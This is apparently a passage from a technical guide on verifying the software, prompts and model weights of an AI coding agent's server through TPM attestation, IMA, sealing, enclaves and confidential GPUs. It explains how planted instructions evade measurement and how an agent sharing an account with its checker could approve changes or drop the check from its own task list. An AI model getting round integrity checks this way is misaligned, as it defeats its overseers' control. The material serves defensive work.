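Anyone can create a key pair and sign a false quote with it. The verifier must therefore confirm that the signing key is held in a genuine TPM and that this TPM is installed in the coding server.

TPM makers usually install an endorsement key in each chip during manufacture, along with a certificate they sign. According to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, the certificate contains the key's public half and details such as the maker and model. The private half should never leave the chip. A verifier that trusts the maker can use the certificate to recognise a genuine TPM.

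The endorsement key usually can't sign quotes because makers restrict what it can do. The TPM therefore creates a second key to sign them, called the attestation key, which is also restricted. Chiang explains that restricted keys work only on the TPM's own state and on certain challenges, while unrestricted keys are for general use. The restriction matters because an attacker could otherwise write a false quote as an ordinary file and get the TPM to sign it, and the result would look like a real quote.

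A new attestation key has no certificate from the TPM maker, so the verifier needs another way to confirm where it is. Google's *Credential Activation* describes the method:

1. The server sends the verifier the public halves of both keys and a description of what the attestation key may do.
2. The verifier picks a secret and encrypts it for that endorsement key, together with the identity and restrictions of the attestation key.
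3. The server passes the encrypted secret to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it only if it holds both keys and the attestation key matches the description exactly.
4. The server returns the secret.

A correct answer shows that both keys are in the same TPM and that the attestation key has the right restrictions. The company needs to do this only once for each attestation key.

Even a valid quote doesn't show which computer contains the TPM. An attacker who controls the coding server could forward each nonce to a clean computer with its own genuine TPM and return that computer's quote to the verifier. The signature, nonce and log would all pass the verifier's checks. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, which explains the design of a widely used open-source verifier, notes that endorsement certificates contain no information about the computer around the chip. The TPM standard requires operators to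 establish which computer the TPM belongs to but gives them no built-in way to do it.

For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues make the manufacturer responsible for installing two certificates that contain the device's serial number, one to identify the device and one for its attestation key. The verifier uses the first to confirm which device it has reached and the second to check the quote. If the serial numbers don't match, someone may be relaying quotes from a different machine. A company with one server can use a simpler method, in which an administrator reads the endorsement key from the server in person and the verifier rejects every other key. Neither method helps if a thief moves the TPM into another computer, so the server also needs a locked room.

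On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually software that the hosting company runs. According to Keylime, no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs, so customers typically have to trust the host that theirs works correctly. They should at least confirm that the virtual TPM is the host's and not an attacker's. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers look up each virtual machine's endorsement key. Confidential virtual machines, which a later section covers, can reduce the need to trust the host.

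### Passports and background checks

The verifier's decision has to reach the code repository, which is the relying party. The RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues describes two routes.

In the passport model, the coding server sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it shows to the repository as a traveller shows a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the repository. The repository can't interpret this, so it forwards the evidence to the verifier and receives the result directly, like an employer who contacts an applicant's former school.

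The passport model puts less load on the verifier. The server can show one result to several relying parties, and they can go on accepting it for a while if the verifier is offline. But an attacker who takes over the server at ten o'clock can still use a result issued at nine. Red Hat considers the background-check model a better fit for confidential computing, notably because it lets an operator revoke access at any time. With this model, however, the verifier must be available for every request. The repository also handles evidence that may reveal which software versions the server runs, which could help an attacker choose a known flaw. In the example, the agent connects to the repository only a few times an hour, so a background check for each connection is practical.

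The repository needs its own rules for accepting results. It might accept only those less than five minutes old, or let the agent read code but not change it after a partial pass. RATS keeps these rules separate from the verifier's policy, and different people may own them. It also names the parties that supply the verifier with information. An endorser, usually the hardware maker, vouches for the TPM, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. In the example, the security team supplies these measurements for most of the software.

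The repository has to trust the verifier, usually by storing its public key. For more assurance, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party (here, the repository) can first request evidence of the verifier's own state, though someone then has to judge that evidence too.

Thomas and colleagues point out that RATS does not specify which combinations of evidence make sense or in what order to collect them. The order can matter. If a reporting tool measures the agent program first and the kernel second, an attacker can use a corrupted kernel to falsify the first measurement and then repair the kernel before the second. Thomas and colleagues recommend measuring the lower layers first, so that the attacker has only the short time between the two measurements to corrupt the kernel.

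### Files that programs open after start-up

The measurements so far end with the kernel and a few start-up services. The inference and agent programs start later, but Linux can measure them with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs use them.

An administrator writes a policy that selects the files, for example by owner, and the operations that trigger a measurement, such as running or reading a file. When a program performs one of those operations, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to its own log and extends a register, by default PCR 10. IMA can also block a file whose hash is wrong. The Linux kernel documentation lists "measure" rules for measuring files, "appraise" rules for checking their hashes, and rules that exempt files from either. An exemption for the wrong folder would hide everything in it, so the policy belongs in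 the March record. In Thomas and colleagues' system, a start-up script measures the IMA policy before it takes effect. Administrators can add rules while the system runs, but a later rule can't override an earlier one.

IMA can also cover the model weights if a rule applies to files that programs only read. Hashing a hundred gigabytes in full would slow down every start, but a rule can make IMA use the fs-verity root hash that Linux already keeps for the file. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, IMA writes an entry of all zeros if the file has no such hash. It does the same if one program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, because the hash might not match what the first program reads. The verifier should treat an entry of all zeros for the weights as a failure.

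PCR 10 rarely has one correct value, because services start in a slightly different order each time and, as the toy calculation showed, the order affects the result. The verifier therefore has to replay the log and look up each entry in the reference values. Keylime automates this. A small program on the server registers the TPM's keys with a service called the registrar. A separate verifier requests a new quote at regular intervals and compares the start-up log and the IMA log with the company's policy. It can trust the IMA log only if the start-up log passes, since IMA is part of the kernel and a doctored kernel could write false entries.

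Red Hat notes that operators typically use Keylime to detect problems after they occur. If someone starts an altered inference program at noon and the next check is at 12:05, the program runs for five minutes before anyone knows. Operators can shorten the interval between checks, or use IMA's blocking rules for the few files that matter most.

An IMA log is better evidence that something bad ran than that everything is fine now. An entry records a file's contents when a program used it, and someone may have changed the file since. The TPM also doesn't check who extends a register, so an attacker can add false entries that look like IMA's own, as Keylime warns. An attacker who has run an altered agent program could add an entry with the approved hash to suggest that the approved version is back. But the attacker can't remove the earlier entry, so the verifier will still find the altered program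 if it checks every entry, as it always should, and not only the latest one for each file.

### Approved programs that read unmeasured text

IMA policies often cover the programs that run but not the files those programs read, so they can miss instructions that a program takes from text. If an administrator runs a script directly, with `./deploy.sh`, the kernel treats the script as a program and IMA measures it. If the administrator types `sh deploy.sh`, the kernel starts the shell, `sh`, which reads the script as ordinary text. The log then has an entry for the approved shell but none for the script. The Linux kernel's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page describes the same limitation in IPE, a related mechanism that lets only approved code run. IPE also can't check code that a program generates in memory, because there is no approved file to compare it with.

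A kernel patch by Sassu and Zohar closes part of this gap. It lets an interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as the shell) request that the kernel measure and check a script before it runs. Developers have to add this request to the interpreter, so an older version of Python, for instance, would run scripts as before. An interpreter that makes the request can still ignore the result.

If the measurement policy covers only programs, the log for an AI agent misses much more than a few scripts. The agent program is in effect an interpreter of prompts. It reads a system prompt, tool descriptions and notes, and passes them to a model whose output decides what happens next. Adding a line to the system prompt changes no program file, so the log entries stay the same. The agent also writes short scripts as part of its normal work and runs them with an approved copy of Python, and the log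 may show only that Python started, whatever the scripts do.

The team can narrow the gap in two ways:

- It can add IMA rules for reading the system prompt, the tool list and the permission settings, all of which have reference values. The memory file has none, so a rule for it would add a new entry after many tasks without giving the verifier anything to compare.
- The agent program can hash the finished text of its instructions and extend a PCR with the result before it sends the first request to the model. This also covers instructions that arrive over the network or that the program puts together from several files. The method depends on the agent program doing it honestly, so the verifier must first find the approved agent program in the IMA log.

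Neither method covers the repository files the agent opens or the tasks people give it, because nobody can record a reference value for text that doesn't exist yet. If someone plants an instruction in one of those files, every measurement will still match its reference value.

Some descriptions in the event log can be tampered with too, because the hashes don't cover them. For this reason, the source code of one verifier library, *secureboot.go*, marks its information about where a firmware driver came from as only a hint. An attacker might make a driver from an added card look like part of the mainboard. IMA protects better against this kind of tampering because its hash covers the file's name as well as its contents.

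### Measurements outside the standard log

Some measurements reach the TPM without appearing in the standard event log. Lacko and Švenda investigated how common this is. They wanted an independent record of every command a computer sends to its TPM during startup, because checking a log against a quote can't fully answer the question when both come from the system under test.

The researchers ran each operating system in a virtual machine with a software TPM and placed their tool, TPMSpy, on the connection between the two. TPMSpy passes each message on unchanged and saves a copy. The system inside the virtual machine needs no modification, so the method also works on closed systems such as Windows. The researchers compared the saved commands with the system's own log. They tested Linux systems with versions 245 to 258 of systemd, released between 2020 and 2025, and started each version 1,000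 times on the Linux distribution NixOS. They also recorded Ubuntu, three versions of Fedora, and Windows 11.

The standard log agreed with the recorded commands for the early stages. Later measurements were missing from it, because the programs that made them kept separate records:

| PCR | What extends it | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | IMA, sometimes hundreds of times per start | A virtual file that the kernel provides |
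| 11 (later entries) | systemd, as start-up passes through its phases | A separate systemd log file |
| 15 | systemd, for the machine's identity and disk encryption key | The same systemd log file |

If the coding server sends only the standard log, the verifier's replay of these three registers will not match the quote, even though nobody has tampered with anything. The administrator could stop the alarm by telling the verifier to ignore the three registers, but that would discard all of IMA's evidence about the inference and agent programs. It is better to collect all three records. *An Unified TPM Event Log for Linux*, a talk at the All Systems Go! conference, proposed merging them into a single log for the whole system, because every program that measures something currently has to keep its own.

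The use of the registers also changed between versions. In version 251, systemd's bootloader moved one of its measurements from PCR 8 to PCR 12. Version 245 already extended PCR 8, three versions before the documentation mentioned it, and Lacko and Švenda traced the code back to 2016. On Fedora 43, the expected measurement in PCR 12 and one of the measurements in PCR 15 were missing, even with the settings that should have produced the full set. The company can't rely on the manual alone when it writes its policy, so it should record fresh measurements on its clean computer after every systemd update.

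TPMSpy can't detect a component that nothing measures. Such a component sends no command to the TPM, so the recorded commands, the log and the quote all agree without it. To find these gaps, the team can change one layer at a time on a spare machine, from the firmware settings to a word in the system prompt, then restart the machine and request a quote after each change. If the registers and logs don't reflect a change, the check doesn't cover that layer.

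## Checking on the machine itself

The coding server can't always rely on a second machine to check it. It may have to unlock its disk before it has a network connection, and a small company may not run a verifier at all. But the server can't simply use its own operating system to check the PCRs, because that system may itself be compromised, as Garrett explains in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*. Garrett suggests using a trusted device nearby, connected by USB or Bluetooth. Alternatively, the comparison can run in a part of the server that the checked software can't alter. The table lists the options, roughly from hardest to easiest to defeat.

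| Check | What does the comparing | What an attacker needs to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing | The TPM | A flaw in the TPM, or the key that signs approved values |
| Local attestation | A second protected program | A flaw in the processor's isolation |
| Verified disk image | The kernel | Control of the kernel |
| Separate hash checker | An ordinary program | Administrator rights |
| Checker that the agent runs | A program the agent starts | Control of the agent |

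### Sealing a key to the approved start-up

Suppose the company keeps the model weights and the agent's files on an encrypted disk. Sealing means encrypting the disk's key so that the TPM releases it only when chosen PCRs hold approved values. On Linux it works like this:

1. A setup program generates a random disk key and gives it to the TPM with a policy, which is a rule about the PCRs.
2. The TPM encrypts the disk key with a key of its own. The setup program stores the result on the disk, where anyone may read it.
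3. At each start, a program in the initial disk image sends the encrypted key back to the TPM.
4. The TPM compares its PCRs with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the disk key and returns it, and the kernel unlocks the disk.

The toy register from the previous section shows what happens in three different starts if the policy requires the value 86:

| Start | Measurements | Register | Disk |
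|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12, 30, 5 | 86 | Unlocks |
| Doctored bootloader | 12, 31, 5 | 6 | Stays locked |
| Approved new kernel | 12, 30, 8 | 95 | Stays locked |

In the second start, the attacker controls everything from the bootloader onwards but still can't read the weights. Altered software could print "check passed", but it can't produce the key needed to decrypt the weights. Editing the event log doesn't help, because the TPM never reads it.

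The third start ends in a lockout. The security team approved the new kernel, but the register now holds 95, and the TPM can't distinguish an approved update from an attack. A user on ArchWiki's *Talk:Systemd cryptenroll* described a similar case in January 2024. After a firmware update, the disk wouldn't unlock, and the user had to reinstall the system because they hadn't saved the recovery key.

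A recovery key is a long random passphrase that also unlocks the disk. It works whatever values the PCRs hold, so an administrator should find out why the TPM withheld its own key before typing in the recovery key. A tampered bootloader could show a convincing prompt and save what the administrator types.

Choosing other PCRs makes lockouts rarer. The manual page *systemd-cryptenroll(1)* advises against PCRs 0 and 2, which change with firmware updates, and prefers PCR 7, which covers the Secure Boot settings and certificates. But PCR 7 still changes when an update adds a flawed bootloader to the deny list. PCR 7 is also a looser check, since an old bootloader signed under the same certificate can leave it at its approved value.

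### Updates without a lockout

The policy can name a public key instead of the value 86. The TPM then releases the disk key if the current PCR value has a valid signature made with the matching private key. Before installing the new kernel, the security team calculates that the register will hold 95, signs that value and installs the signature alongside the kernel. At the next start, the TPM checks the signature and compares the signed value with its register. They match, so the disk unlocks without anyone sealing the key again. The doctored bootloader still produces 6, which has no valid signature, so the disk stays locked.

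This works only if the team can predict the value. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* (2022), a design for Linux start-up, describes this as very hard with the bootloader GRUB, which measures the path it takes through its instructions as well as the code. The design combines the kernel, the initial disk image and the start-up options into one file, called a unified kernel image. The measurements of that file go into PCR 11, which is zero until then, so whoever builds the file can calculate the result. The signature is stored in an unmeasured part of the same file, because measuring it would change the value being signed.

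Old signatures stay valid, as with the signed baselines described earlier. Planas's *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026) explains that on openSUSE, a Linux distribution, an attacker could copy today's kernel, initial disk image and signature from the unencrypted boot partition, then restore them after someone publishes a flaw in them.

The owner could create a new signing key and reseal every disk key. By default, openSUSE now stores the policy in the TPM's memory instead, so an update can replace the old one. This requires a feature added to the TPM standard in 2016, which some older chips lack.

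Planas notes that the private signing key can be stored on the encrypted disk, which makes updates convenient. But like the key that signs the March record, it is safer on the security team's machine, where an attacker who takes over the server can't reach it.

Sealing checks only how the machine started. Once the kernel has the disk key, any program with enough rights can read the files. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* proposes limiting the damage by extending PCR 11 with a fixed word when the initial disk image hands over to the main system. The register then no longer matches the value signed for unlocking the disk, so an intruder who arrives later can't get the TPM to release the key again. The design also requires encryption on the connection between the TPM and the processor, because someone with physical access could otherwise read the key there. Instead of a TPM, a remote service can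 hold the key to the weights, as a later section describes.

### Two protected programs on one processor

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system can't read or change. Through local attestation, two enclaves on the same processor can check each other at any time without a network connection.

Imagine that the company puts the program that enforces the agent's permissions in one enclave. A second enclave runs a small key keeper, which holds the password to the code repository. With Intel's enclave technology, SGX, the check has five steps:

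1. The permission program asks the processor for a report addressed to the key keeper.
2. The processor fills in the permission program's measurement, which it took while loading the program. It adds an authentication code, calculated with a secret key that only the processor and the key keeper can obtain.
3. The permission program sends the report to the key keeper through the operating system.
4. The key keeper recalculates the authentication code. If it matches, the report came from this processor and nobody has altered it.
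5. The key keeper compares the measurement with a reference value in its own code and hands over the password only if they are the same.

The permission program can't misreport its own measurement, because the processor writes it into the report. The operating system carries the report and can fail to deliver it, but can't forge one. A nonce from the key keeper prevents the reuse of old reports, as it does with quotes. The processor can also seal the password to the original key keeper's measurement, so that if an attacker replaces the key keeper with a version that accepts any measurement, the replacement can't decrypt the password.

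*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) points out that developers spend substantial time adapting programs to enclaves and that hardware flaws are very hard to fix afterwards. In the example, the enclaves also leave out the language model, which runs on the graphics processor.

### Read-only disk images

An administrator could edit the system prompt and the disk would still unlock afterward, because the policy covers the kernel but not the prompt. A verified disk image fixes this. It is a complete read-only file system with a hash tree over all its blocks, like the tree for the weight file. The Linux mechanism for this is dm-verity.

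The team builds the disk image in March and puts its root hash in the start-up options of the unified kernel image. Poettering proposed tying disks to kernel images this way in a talk at a Linux developers' conference. The measurement in PCR 11 covers the root hash, and through it every block of the disk image. The kernel checks each block when a program reads it, so if someone removes the disk and changes one word of the system prompt, the agent program gets a read error instead of the altered prompt.

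The kernel makes the comparison, so the agent can't interfere with it. The agent also can't loosen its permission settings in the image, even if someone plants an instruction to do so. Nobody can add files to the image, including optional settings files that were absent in March.

The memory file and the code repository have to go on a separate, writable disk. This leaves an opening if the agent program also looks for settings in a writable place, such as the user's home folder. An attacker who controls the kernel can turn off the comparison. If the prompt is in the image, changing a line of it requires a new image and a new root hash, which is inconvenient for a team that edits its prompts every week.

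### Hash checks by ordinary software

An ordinary program can compare hashes without special hardware or a restart. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a check of this kind that compares the model, tools and system prompt, and its experiments measure how much this helps when nobody attacks the checker. In the simulation, the researchers tried each attack with five wordings on five models, three times each, and a panel of AI judges decided whether the system had stopped it.

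| Change | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool | 81% | 100% |
| An extra instruction in the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, the model swap went undetected because the substitute model did the task it was given. The other two attacks sometimes failed even without the check because the model refused to comply. Comparing the model and tools took about 0.2 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call lasting seconds.

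The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the attacks changed exactly the three things the program compares. Attacks that hide instructions in data the agent reads change none of them, and the system stopped only about half of these attacks with or without the check. The check also ran only once, on the first agent a request reached, not on the agents that received it later.

The check leaves out the program files, the container and the host machine, and it runs in the agent's own process, so the paper offers no guarantee against someone who controls the host. On the coding server, an attacker with administrator rights could replace the inference program or edit the comparison so that it always succeeds. The researchers also released a package that sends a signed report to other organisations, but the agent's host produces the report, so a compromised host can send a false one.

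### A checker in the agent's own workspace

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, keeps an agent's instructions in text files in a workspace folder. ClawHub's *soul-guardian* add-on checks these files for changes. When the user sets it up, it saves approved copies and their SHA-256 hashes. At each check, it hashes the files again and records any differences.

What happens next depends on the file. If one of two core instruction files, `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md`, has changed, the add-on overwrites it with the approved copy and prints an alert. For five others, including `MEMORY.md`, it only prints an alert. It ignores the notes in the memory folder, which change all the time. (A later section covers how often checks on such files raise false alarms.)

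By default, the approved copies are in the workspace too, where the agent can probably write to them. ClawHub recommends moving them elsewhere, ideally to a separate machine, and restricting access. The restriction helps only if the agent and the checker run under different accounts. Otherwise the agent has the same access as the checker and could also run the command that approves a change. That command takes the approver's name as an option, and according to the documentation, the add-on can't prove who made a change.

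The recommended setup also relies on the agent to run the check. The user adds two lines to `HEARTBEAT.md`, the agent's list of regular tasks, telling it to run the checker and pass any alert on to the user. An attacker who can edit that file can delete the two lines. The add-on would normally report the change, but only if something still runs it. It is better to run the check from the operating system's scheduler, because it then doesn't depend on the agent remembering or agreeing to run it. The add-on also has a mode that checks every 30 seconds.

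Restoring a file undoes the edit but not what the agent did after reading the altered file. If the agent copied a planted instruction into the memory folder, the instruction will still be there after the repair. If the approved copy already contained a malicious line, the add-on will put the line back each time the user deletes it, until someone approves the corrected file. The add-on is still useful against accidental edits and careless agents, as long as the user reads the files before approving them.

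### Why a program cannot vouch for itself

Moving the approved copies to another machine doesn't help if the agent program being checked still reports its own hash. When the verifier asks for the hash, an altered program can send a stored copy of the approved version's hash instead of calculating one from its own file.

The verifier could ask for a hash of the program file combined with a nonce, which rules out a stored answer. But the altered program can keep a copy of the original file and hash that with the nonce. The verifier could then ask for a hash of the machine's whole memory, to leave no room for a copy. The altered program could still compress some of the original data to make room, or get the answer from another computer.

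When a program checks itself, an altered version can calculate the same answer as the approved one, because the attacker has the same data. A TPM avoids this because the program can't reach the measurement or the signing key. Without such hardware, the verifier needs to check something that altered software can't imitate. Several researchers have proposed timing the answer, because an altered program has to do extra work to hide the change.

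### Timing the answer

SWATT, an early system for small embedded devices, made the device calculate a checksum over its memory in an unpredictable order while the verifier timed it. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, brought the idea to an ordinary PC processor in 2005:

1. The verifier notes the time and sends a random number.
2. A small checking program on the PC calculates a checksum over its own instructions, starting from that number, and returns it.
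3. The verifier, which has a copy of the checking program, confirms that the checksum is correct and arrived in time.
4. The checking program then hashes the program that the verifier wants to examine, sends the hash and starts that program.

An attacker who alters the checking program can direct its memory reads to a clean copy, but this takes extra instructions. Because the checksum code keeps the processor fully busy, these should cause a noticeable delay. Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to protect a program that looks for changes in the Linux kernel, and the program detected every publicly known rootkit (malware that hides in the operating system) for the kernel version they tested. Unlike a start-up measurement, the result applies to the software running now.

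The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier knows the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay.
- The machine has one processor, which runs one thread at a time.
- No other computer helps with the calculation.
- The attacker hasn't changed the hardware or the firmware of attached devices.
- Nobody can write a faster version of the checksum code. If someone could, the attacker could spend the time saved on hiding the change.

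Seshadri and colleagues could not prove the last assumption and called the proof an open problem. The coding server would not meet most of the other assumptions, because it has many processor cores, its clock speed varies with load, and it needs its network connection for work.

Researchers have also found ways around the early systems. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presents attacks on SWATT and a related scheme, including one that compresses code to make room for malware. *Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, reports that researchers defeated Pioneer by manipulating the processor's stored translations of memory addresses. Pioneer also doesn't account for an attacker who runs the whole operating system inside a virtual machine.

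Network delay limits the method further. *ASSURED* (2018) judges it unsuitable for use over the internet because the timing assumptions hold only for a direct connection. However, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues used a system like Pioneer to detect attacks across 10 links of a company network. The attacker's code was only 1.7% slower on average, a difference of 17 milliseconds if a checksum takes one second. A company network may be steady enough to reveal such a small difference, but delays on the internet often vary too much.

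Doku and Dinda revived the approach for small devices. Their system restores a saved memory state, then makes the device read 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in random order while a separate microcontroller times it. Malware that stays in that memory displaces some of the original data, which it must fetch back from slower memory on each pass to give the right answer.

A clean run took about 9.6 seconds and typically varied by 185 microseconds. The researchers simulated the smallest attack they could devise, which swapped one word of memory on each pass. The attack added about 4,000 microseconds with ordinary memory and about 1,000 with a faster kind. In 50 runs of each, all three of their statistical methods caught every attack, though one method also flagged 9% of the clean runs in one comparison.

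Reading the device's full 4 gigabytes once took about 28 minutes. The evidence was weaker at that scale, where only one of two statistical tests clearly separated attacked runs from clean ones. At the same speed, reading 100 gigabytes of weights once would take almost 12 hours. The method also requires a fixed clock speed, idle peripherals and a timer wired to the device. Doku and Dinda expect firmware interrupts to cause particular trouble on x86 processors, which most servers use.

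Its main attraction is that it uses no secret keys, so an attacker who has stolen every key on a device gains nothing. This could make it worthwhile for a small controller with no TPM. The company's server has a TPM, and sealing the disk key to the TPM would take far less effort.

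## Confidential machines, GPUs and model weights

The checks so far cover the coding server's main processor, its start-up software and its disk. But the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and firmware. And if the company moves the agent to a rented server, the hosting provider controls the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change a virtual machine's memory, so it could alter the agent program after start-up without changing any PCR.

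In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts and isolates the memory. The hypervisor can still pause the machine or switch it off, but it can't read the memory or change it undetected. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both are trusted execution environments (TEEs), like the enclaves in the previous section, but each holds a whole operating system, so the company doesn't have to rewrite the agent program.

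### What the processor measures at launch

The hypervisor supplies the first contents of the virtual machine's memory and could supply the wrong ones. The processor therefore measures the memory page by page as it builds the machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's processors do this. A separate security processor on the chip keeps a running hash, the launch digest, and updates it for each page:

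`digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old, page hash, address, page type, permissions)`

SHA-384 belongs to the same family as SHA-256 but produces longer hashes. The digest calculation resembles a TPM's extend operation, except that it also covers where each page goes and which parts of the machine may use it. Moving a page therefore changes the final digest, even if its contents stay the same. The security processor finalizes the digest when the launch ends.

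On a typical machine that starts directly into Linux, the digest covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial disk image, the start-up options and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or the network, which on the coding server includes the agent program, the weights, the system prompt and the permission settings. The hosting company could replace all four without changing the digest.

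The team can extend the coverage by putting the root hash of a verified disk image in the measured start-up options, as in the previous section. Or it can include a small program in the initial disk image that checks every other component before that component starts. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) describes a commercial service that uses such a program to enforce a measured configuration file and collect the GPU's evidence. Gloria Z considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. For example, an unmeasured environment variable can change what a measured program does.

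Intel's TDX also hashes the initial memory as it builds the machine. It adds registers that software inside the machine can extend later, much like PCRs. AMD's processors have no such registers, but they divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. A small monitor at the highest level can run a software TPM that the rest of the machine can't alter. The launch digest covers the monitor, so the customer can check which virtual TPM is running and no longer has to rely on the hosting company's.

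### The processor's signed report

Software inside an AMD machine can request a signed report from the security processor at any time. The verifier should look at more than the launch digest:

| Field | What it contains | What the verifier should require |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch digest | The reference value |
| Policy | Rules fixed at launch | Debugging switched off, because it would expose the memory |
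| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by software inside the machine | A fresh nonce and any expected hashes |
| Reported firmware version | The version tied to the signing key | No version with a known flaw |
| Platform information | Security features of the physical machine | The features the team relies on |

The chip derives its signing key from a secret fused into it at the factory and from its firmware versions. After a firmware update, the chip can sign with a new key, and verifiers can refuse signatures tied to the old version. AMD certifies each chip's keys with an intermediate key for the processor family, and certifies that intermediate key with a root key.

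Software inside the machine can use the 64 bytes of report data to tie the report to other data. If the verifier opens an encrypted connection to the coding server, the software can put a hash of the connection's public key in this field. The verifier then knows that the connection ends inside the measured machine and not at a program on the host that forwards the machine's reports. If the software needs more than 64 bytes, it can write a longer document and put the document's hash in the field.

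### How a GPU proves what it is

The main processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, which is a separate computer with its own memory and start-up code. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and produce reports of their own. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on the H100, much of whose software is secret, by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. A program inside the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU as follows:

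1. It collects a chain of five certificates. One covers the key that signs reports, one identifies the individual GPU, and the other three lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks each signature and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the GPU. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
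4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for them.
5. It compares the hashes. If they all match, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

The GPU derives its report-signing key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, so altered firmware would produce a different key. NVIDIA publishes the reference values, so the company using the GPU doesn't have to record them on a clean machine.

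The main processor and the GPU agree on encryption keys because the hosting company controls the connection between them. Data passes through a shared area of memory that the host can see, so each side encrypts or signs what it puts there. In confidential mode, the GPU also hides almost all its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register space, and only 1,042 still returned a value. They could not tell what every one of these does, since NVIDIA doesn't document them.

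They also found that some information about management commands is unencrypted. The host can see when the driver issues such commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting this information too. Their tests used a single GPU, and they could not examine NVIDIA's closed software for running computations.

For accelerators with no confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a fallback in which the main processor or the hypervisor gives only the protected machine access to the accelerator. According to the guide, this protection is incomplete because data travels between the machine and the accelerator unencrypted.

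### Tying the two reports together

A verifier that receives one report from the main processor and one from a GPU can't assume that both come from the same server. The hosting company could run the agent on an unprotected GPU and send a genuine report from a different GPU.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, a system that links the main processor's report to the GPU's. When a user sends a nonce, Omega puts three things into the report data field of the main processor's report: the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report, and a hash of the public key for the user's encrypted connection. If each takes 32 bytes, the three don't fit in the 64-byte field, but a program can hash them together first. The user receives both reports, hashes the GPU's report and compares the result with what the main processor signed.

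The hash shows which GPU report the software in the virtual machine supplied, but it doesn't by itself show that the GPU is attached to that machine. The user has to trust that the measured software checked the GPU it is actually using. The GPU's evidence is therefore only as reliable as the main processor's, because anyone who can forge the main processor's report can include the hash of any GPU report they like.

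### A genuine GPU can run the wrong weights

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, which are the same whatever model it runs. If the hosting company replaced the coding model with a cheaper one, the GPU would still pass every check. Evidence about the weights has to come from the software that loads them.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU certificates and report | A genuine GPU with approved firmware | Which model it runs |
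| Main processor's report | The approved start-up software in a protected machine | Files loaded later |
| Hash of the weights, taken by a measured program | Which weights the program read | Whether it used them for a given answer |

The third kind of evidence requires a careful hashing method. Gloria Z warns that a poor one can give the same hash to two models with significantly different properties, even if the hash function is sound. Suppose a program joins the numbers in each layer and hashes the result without the layer's shape. Six numbers in two rows of three would have the same hash as the same numbers in three rows of two, although the two layers calculate different things. Hashing whole files, as in the March record, avoids this because the files include the shapes.

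If the program hashes the weights and then quantizes them while loading, the hash describes the files on disk, not the numbers in the GPU's memory. The team also has to measure the conversion program and its settings.

Even complete evidence applies to only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the host can start a second virtual machine with a different model or without monitoring, and neither can detect the other. The code repository should therefore accept connections only from the attested machine, which it can identify by the connection key in the machine's attestation report.

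### Releasing the key to the weights

Suppose the company retrains its model on private code and wants to keep the new weights secret from the hosting company. It can store them on the rented disk in encrypted form and keep the key elsewhere. Like sealing, this makes decryption depend on the software that started, but a remote service decides instead of the TPM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four steps:

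1. A key service outside the protected machine holds the key to the weights.
2. The protected machine opens an encrypted connection to the service.
3. It sends a signed attestation report that includes a temporary public key.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.

Only the protected machine has the private half of the temporary key, so a program that intercepts the reply can't decrypt it. If the encryption detects changes and the inference program accepts only weights that decrypt correctly with the released key, the hosting company can't substitute other weights.

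The company can put the key service in three places:

| Location | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company's own key service | It often has built-in rules for attestation | Anyone who takes over the account or the hosting company can change the rules |
| A machine the company controls | The hosting company can't change the rules | The company has to build a secure service and check the reports correctly |
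| Inside a protected machine | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, partly because the machine may have no safe permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the first option the most convenient, but an intruder with the company's administrator account could grant themselves access with a simple edit. They read guidance from the research organisation RAND as effectively requiring the third option for models that need protection from state-backed thieves. They recommend logging every key release in all three cases. For especially risky models, the service could also stay offline until someone needs to load the weights.

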